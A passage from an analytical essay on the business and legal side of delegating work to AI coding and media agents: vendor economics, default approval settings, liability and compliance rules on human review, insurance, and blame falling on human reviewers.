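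Much of this revenue comes from large organisations. Cognition names Goldman Sachs, NASA and the US Navy among its customers, and reports that Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers. Such customers have old systems, strict access rules and several suppliers, so they have the most use for a vendor that connects an agent to all of it. Devin can also start work by itself in response to events in Slack, GitHub or Linear, a task tracker. Cognition is therefore selling a whole agent with its infrastructure, and its success is weak evidence of how a startup that sells only one of the parts would do.

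Cognition may also be spending heavily to earn its revenue. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported in August that sales were surging at Cognition and several other companies that build on AI models, despite competition from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that Cognition was using up cash quickly. If Cognition charges less for agent work than it costs to provide, some customers will leave when the price goes up.

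Manus, a general-purpose agent that can browse the web and write reports, launched in March 2025 and reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reports that Meta told its staff to phase Manus out and that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy it back.

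Manus is independent again because of a government order, so its independence is poor evidence of what the market wants. Better evidence is that in October it raised over $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid for it. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports that Meta meanwhile built its own agent app, Muse. Meta could therefore offer an agent without owning Manus.

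ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told some users on 11 August that it would delete everything they had generated since Meta bought the company, and gave them until 23 August to save it. A company that relies on its vendor's logs to show who approved what has reason to keep its own copy.

Video companies have tried both arrangements. Higgsfield gives marketers access to several companies' video models in one product. In January 2026 it announced an annual revenue run rate of $200 million and a valuation of more than $1.3 billion. Runway trains its own models and has built an agent around them, and investors valued it at $5.3 billion in February. The case for using several models is probably stronger in video than in code, because one model may be better at faces and another at camera movement, and a single film could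 use both. But Adobe also offers other companies' models inside programs that many designers already pay for.

### Reselling model use as it gets cheaper

Whether falling unit costs help a company that resells model use depends on how it charges. Suppose a vendor adds 20% to whatever the model costs. It earns $10 on a task with $50 of model use. If the cost falls to $5, it earns $1 on the same task and needs ten times as many tasks to earn the same total.

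A vendor that charges a fixed subscription has the opposite problem. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and uses tokens that cost the vendor $15. If heavier use raises that cost by 60% despite cheaper tokens, as in the earlier example, the vendor spends $24 and loses $4 a month. Cursor had this problem in 2025. Dotan found that the largest losses came from individual developers who used their subscriptions heavily. Company contracts, which charged partly by use, did much better.

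Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) ÷ revenue

Established software companies usually have gross margins of 70% to 80%. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* puts Cursor's at minus 23% for the quarter that ended in January 2026, meaning Cursor spent $123 on providing its product for every $100 of revenue. The margin turned slightly positive that spring. The Information also cites Cursor as a startup that counts part of its model costs as marketing, which raises its gross margin without changing its total loss.

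Cursor improved its margin mainly by buying less from its competitors. Sacra attributes the improvement to Cursor's own model and to choosing cheaper models for each request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reports that Cursor built its model from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Open models help separate vendors because a supplier can't withdraw a model they already have, and several companies can compete to run it.

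Vendors that charge for a finished result are in the best position for a while. If a customer pays $100 for each accepted change and the vendor's model costs fall from $50 to $5, its profit rises from $50 to $95. These vendors also gain from using fewer tokens, whereas a company that sells tokens loses revenue. Manus's latest harness should cut token use by 23.2% on some tasks, according to Deutscher, and Cognition claims savings of up to 40% on Devin sessions. But a competitor can soon offer the same change for $80, and then for $40. A model maker can charge the least, because it pays only for computing, while a reseller pays the model maker's price.

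### What happened to container orchestration

Cloud computing went through a similar change in the 2010s. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and orchestration software decides which machine runs each container and restarts those that fail. Google released its orchestration software, Kubernetes, for free in 2014. Around 2015 companies could choose between several orchestration products, including ones from the startups Docker and Mesosphere. By mid-2018 Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered to run Kubernetes for their customers. Docker sold its enterprise business in 2019, and Mesosphere changed its name and shifted its focus to Kubernetes.

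From 2020 Amazon charged ten cents an hour, or about $73 a month, to manage a Kubernetes cluster, while customers might spend thousands on the machines in it. Cloud companies could sell cluster management cheaply because it helped them sell machines. Model makers have the same reason to give away task queues and workspaces, which help them sell model use. Some companies that worked across several cloud providers also did well. Datadog, which monitors software wherever it runs, went public in 2019. The same year IBM paid $34 billion for Red Hat, partly to get its version of Kubernetes, which runs on any large cloud. Given this precedent, it is reasonable to expect that general task queues will become nearly free and that logs and controls covering several makers' agents will remain a business.

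The precedent is weaker in two respects. First, Kubernetes belongs to a neutral foundation and works in much the same way everywhere, so customers could switch clouds without learning a new system. Agents have a few such standards, including one for connecting them to outside tools, but each maker tunes its harness to its own models. If makers build delegation tools into their products, customers could therefore be tied to one supplier more tightly than they were in the cloud. Second, nobody has to judge whether a container's work is any good, so cloud providers could build in orchestration without changing what anyone had to approve. The software around an agent, by contrast, determines when a person can see the agent's work.

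### Who decides how often people are asked

A company that assembles its own tools decides which actions need approval. If the tools are built into a mass-market assistant, the assistant's maker decides for everyone who keeps the default settings, as many people do. Anthropic's researchers thought that newcomers to Claude Code might be approving each action simply because that was the default.

Suppose a million people each give an assistant ten tasks a week, and it asks one question per task that takes two minutes to answer. Together they spend about 333,000 hours a week answering. If the maker changes the default so that the assistant asks on only one task in ten, that update removes 300,000 hours of human oversight a week without any user choosing it. This may well be an improvement, given how poorly people judge a long series of prompts. But the same default will apply to a shop's payment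 code and somebody's holiday photos. If the assistant fails to ask about some kind of dangerous action, it will fail to ask every user, though a correction will also reach them all at once.

Defaults can also suit the vendor's finances. Cursor offered its Composer 2 model in a standard version and a faster one that it said was equally intelligent. The faster version cost three times as much per token and was the default, according to The Decoder. Some users will pay for speed, but others probably never noticed the choice. Vendors could also set approval defaults in their own interest. A vendor that charges by use earns more when agents run without stopping, while one that fears bad publicity may ask for approval more often than its users would like.

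Large customers can protect themselves. Claude Code lets a company's administrators set rules that employees can't override, and a bank can demand further protections in its contract. A small online shop doesn't have the staff or bargaining power to do this, so if delegation tools become built-in features, their default settings will probably matter most for the smallest businesses.

When delegation tools become built-in features, this also changes who does the remaining human work. Specialists now set up workspaces, connect agents to ticket systems and write instructions that keep long runs on course. *Fragments* advised senior engineers who were tired of approving changes to move to this work on the harness. If model makers include a good harness with every subscription, there will be less of it to do. Work specific to one business will remain, such as recording a shop's rule that it must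 never hold a customer's money without an order. Somebody has to know that rule, but writing it down may take an afternoon and doesn't require a permanent job.

People who have never managed software will have to decide whether to accept an agent's work on it. A shop owner with no engineer could ask a general assistant to move the shop's website to a new payment provider, then approve the change after trying one purchase. The owner can see that the page looks right and that the money arrived, but probably won't think to test what happens when a customer closes the browser tab halfway through a payment. Separate vendors might find a lasting business in providing the human review that the large products don't offer. An hour of an experienced engineer's time would cost the owner about $100, which is little to spend on protecting a checkout. The owner would first have to know that the review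 was worth buying, so the assistant's default would matter here too. It could suggest an outside reviewer whenever a change affects payments, or it could just show an "Approve" button.

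## Who answers for delegated work under law and contract

If the shop's new checkout charges customers twice, the shop owes them refunds whether or not anyone reviewed the change. The claim that responsibility will keep people overseeing agents combines three separate requirements: that someone be liable for harm, that someone be able to stop or correct the agent, and that someone review each piece of work before it goes into use. Only the third can guarantee people a reviewing role, and it is the least common of the three in law and contracts. Some standards that require review accept a machine as the reviewer.

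### Liability without review

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Air Canada was liable for an answer that no employee had checked, but the ruling didn't require it to have anyone check the chatbot's future answers.

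The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Where liability depends on carelessness, human review can help a company defend itself. The shop would have a stronger defense if it could show that an experienced engineer had read the payment code. But good automated tests might also count as reasonable care, and if AI reviewers become clearly better than people at finding faults, a court might ask why the shop hadn't used one.

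Review matters less where liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble says that the law should treat developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

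Suppose a company sells a photo app, and an update written by an agent deletes customers' family pictures. Human review of the update isn't among the defences the directive lists. The company could escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may remove this defence. Showing that its own engineer missed the bug wouldn't be enough. The company also couldn't use its terms of sale to avoid liability to customers, or pay them less because a third party's mistake contributed to the damage.

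Review could still prevent the defect, and good records could help in court. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company does not. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep test results and logs of what its agents did, but software can keep those without a human reviewer.

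The directive also covers only some delegated work. It applies only to harm suffered by individuals, and only to death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Property used only for work is excluded. A customer who was charged twice has suffered none of these harms and would have to rely on other law, such as the contract with the shop. The bottle film would probably fall outside the directive too, because, according to its preamble, the content of media files is not a product.

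### The power to intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

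Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

Article 14 doesn't cover delegating ordinary software and media work. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. Rewriting a checkout or making an advertisement isn't one of them. If the shop had an agent build a program to rank job applicants, that program would normally be high-risk. Its provider would have to test and document it, and people would have to be able to oversee its use, but Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to read the agent's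 code line by line. An agent that assigned tasks to the shop's employees based on their past behaviour could also be high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that, according to Cooley, took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

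### Whether an agent can be the reviewer

Payment-card rules relate more closely to the shop engineer's work. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies to review custom software for security weaknesses before release if it runs on systems that handle card data or connect to them. The review can be manual, automated or both. If people review the code, the reviewer must know about secure coding and must not be the author, and a manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer must approve the release. A shop that sends customers to its payment provider's page has far fewer requirements to meet.

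A company that reviews agent-written code by hand therefore needs two people. A company that uses automated review doesn't have to meet these conditions, but it must still make sure that only reviewed and approved changes reach its live systems. In its guidance on AI, the PCI Security Standards Council advises against letting AI give this management-level approval, because an AI system can't accept responsibility. The Council also advises companies not to fully automate the whole process from writing software to deploying it, and to be able to hold one person responsible for what the AI does.

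The guidance isn't binding, and although it seems to firmly demand a person in the loop, it leaves that person's role open. Agents may write, test and deploy software and provide input to the approval decision. For security patches, the responsible person may approve each system separately or, if a risk analysis supports it, give one blanket approval, which could cover thousands of changes that nobody has read. The PCI Security Standards Council is stricter about the assessors who check whether companies comply. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) says that AI can't take that role.

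SLSA, a voluntary standard for protecting software against tampering, has the clearest requirement that people review each change. The highest level of SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the code. These can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. One purpose is to stop a single insider from adding malicious code, so the rule would still make sense if agents became better than people at finding bugs.

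SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates components written by others, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions would be hard to fit into this exception, since that engineer could tell it to add a back door.

Audit standards are more flexible. Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines the supplier's controls. The SOC 2 criteria require a company to authorise, test and approve changes, but let it decide how. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a team that accepts one approval, from a person or an AI reviewer, for changes it considers low-risk. Claude Opus reads the change and recommends whether to approve it. A bot account then submits a formal review, which creates the record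 the team needs for SOC 2. The team labels these changes so it can look back at them each week.

It isn't clear how widely auditors accept this. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the compliance company Vanta's forum, a user considering a similar system asks whether anyone has passed an audit with one.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a group of accounting and auditing associations, gives a useful test of whether a human approval is independent. The test is whether management relies on the AI's output as evidence. If AI matches accounting entries to their documents and a manager approves the result by looking only at that output, the company is relying on the AI. The company isn't relying on it if someone repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample. By this test, an owner who approves a payment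 change after reading only the agent's summary is relying on the agent.

COSO allows such reliance but expects more evidence, including a record of the model version and the instructions it received. It wants human checks to be proportionate to the risk, and says that independent validation of AI-related changes can be "human or automated". In one of its examples, an agent posts accounting entries by itself when its confidence is above a tested threshold and sends the rest to people. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, so they mostly control the rule rather than the individual entries.

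### Companies that added or dropped sign-off

The most widely reported attempt to bring back human sign-off, at Amazon, may not have happened. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several outages in its online shop, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained about one outage, in which customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

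Amazon denies that it introduced any such requirement, and says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. If Amazon is right, extra approval of AI-written code would not have prevented the incident that involved AI. In that case, an engineer was already in the loop but trusted the tool and followed bad advice it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

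Another case led to a narrower rule. GeekWire describes a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud system in December 2025. The Financial Times's sources linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The rule requires a second person where an agent could do the most damage, but nobody has to read everything the agent writes.

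The Claude Code team and Meta have instead relaxed sign-off, and both cite how rarely they have to undo changes. If companies keep adjusting sign-off this way, it will probably become stricter after expensive failures and looser after periods with few problems. But such periods are weak evidence about rare disasters. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 changes has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000.

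### Paying for losses instead of review

A company that must pay for its agents' mistakes can try to recover the cost from the AI company, but standard contracts limit how much it can get. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaimed any promise that the output would be correct, and generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid over the previous year. A shop paying $200 a month could therefore recover at most about $2,400 of a $50,000 loss, if it had a valid claim. Both companies promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims, which would help the bottle maker more than the shop. In its consumer terms, OpenAI also told users to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. Users are therefore left to decide how to review the output, and they bear most of the risk.

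Insurance is the obvious alternative. If an insurer will cover the losses for less than an engineer costs, a company may prefer the policy. Whether insurance replaces review depends on how the insurer sets its price. Suppose the shop makes 100 risky changes a month, 4% have a serious defect, and each defect costs $5,000. Reviewing them all takes $10,000 of the engineer's time and catches half of the defects. If the insurer charges 25% more than the expected losses, the shop's monthly costs are:

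| | Premium | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| With review, if the insurer gives a discount for it | $12,500 | $10,000 | $22,500 |
| With review, if the insurer gives no discount | $25,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |

A real policy would usually cover rarer and larger losses, but the same reasoning applies. The shop has a reason to keep review if the insurer considers it when setting the premium, and a reason to stop otherwise. Requiring the shop to pay the first part of each loss would restore some of the incentive to review. However, the insurer would have no reason to insist that a person do the reviewing. If an automated check halved the defects for $1,000 a month, it would earn the same discount, and the shop would choose it over the engineer.

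Insurers are still deciding whether to cover the risks of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. These exclusions took effect in January 2026. Faulty payment code is more likely to lead to a claim on a professional liability policy, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for those policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Under that wording, a software firm could lose its coverage even if an engineer had reviewed every change.

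Some insurers sell cover for AI mistakes. In 2025 Armilla, a company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The policy would be less useful to a company whose agent made about as many mistakes as expected. Insurers also worry that a fault in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, which makes the risk harder to spread. Until insurers cover ordinary agent errors cheaply, many companies will bear these losses themselves, and those that can't afford a large loss have good reason to pay for review.

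### A reviewer to take the blame

Companies might also keep a human reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

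One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand. They had little practice doing this at high altitude and responded badly. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped their skills and the situation they faced.

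An engineer who approves agents' changes could be in a similar position. If the shop's agents produce 200 changes a day and the engineer has an hour to review them, each gets 18 seconds. After a failure, the owner could truthfully say that a qualified person had approved the change. That wouldn't usually protect the shop from customers' claims, because employers generally have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work. But it could protect the managers who chose the agent and allowed only an hour for review, while the engineer might be fired.

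Outside reviewers could take on more of the financial risk if their contracts made them liable. Suppose the shop pays an engineer $100 to spend an hour checking a payment change. If one in 200 approved changes later causes a $50,000 loss, liability would cost the engineer an average of $250 per review. A sensible reviewer would refuse, charge much more or limit the liability in the contract.

Elish's argument isn't a reason to remove every reviewer. An engineer who will take the blame also has a strong reason to reject bad work, if there is time to examine it and the company accepts a refusal. The shop could check whether the engineer catches faults by secretly putting a few known ones in test changes. If most get through, the shop should give the engineer fewer changes to approve before it blames the engineer for missing a fault.
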